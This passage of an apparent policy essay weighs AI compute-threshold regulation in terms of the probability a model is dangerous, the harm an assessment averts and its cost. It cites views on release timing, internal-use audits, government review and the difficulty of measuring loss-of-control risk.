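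The gap between the EU and American compute thresholds implies that regulators have made different guesses about p. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that the risk at any given level of compute was highly uncertain, and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute suggests that p just below the American threshold is higher than lawmakers assumed. More testing could do more to settle p than either of the other two quantities. If developers screened 1,000 smaller models and published the results, both sides would have a better idea of how many dangerous models a threshold misses.

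The value of h depends on whether an assessment changes what happens afterwards. Rinehart argues that the danger from chemical and biological weapons lies in access to the materials, not in AI, and that safeguards built into a model do little against people determined to misuse it. If so, h is small even for a dangerous model. METR takes nearly the opposite view and wants regular outside assessments of internal use throughout the industry.

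People who favour strong oversight disagree about how much harm an assessment averts (h). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reports. On that view, an assessment just before release averts less harm than the same assessment some months earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI-driven AI research, so an assessment may miss two of the gravest risks.

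A regulator's powers affect both h and c. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X. A power to stop releases would raise both h and c. With $5 million a day at stake, even a one-day wait for a decision would cost more than the assessment.
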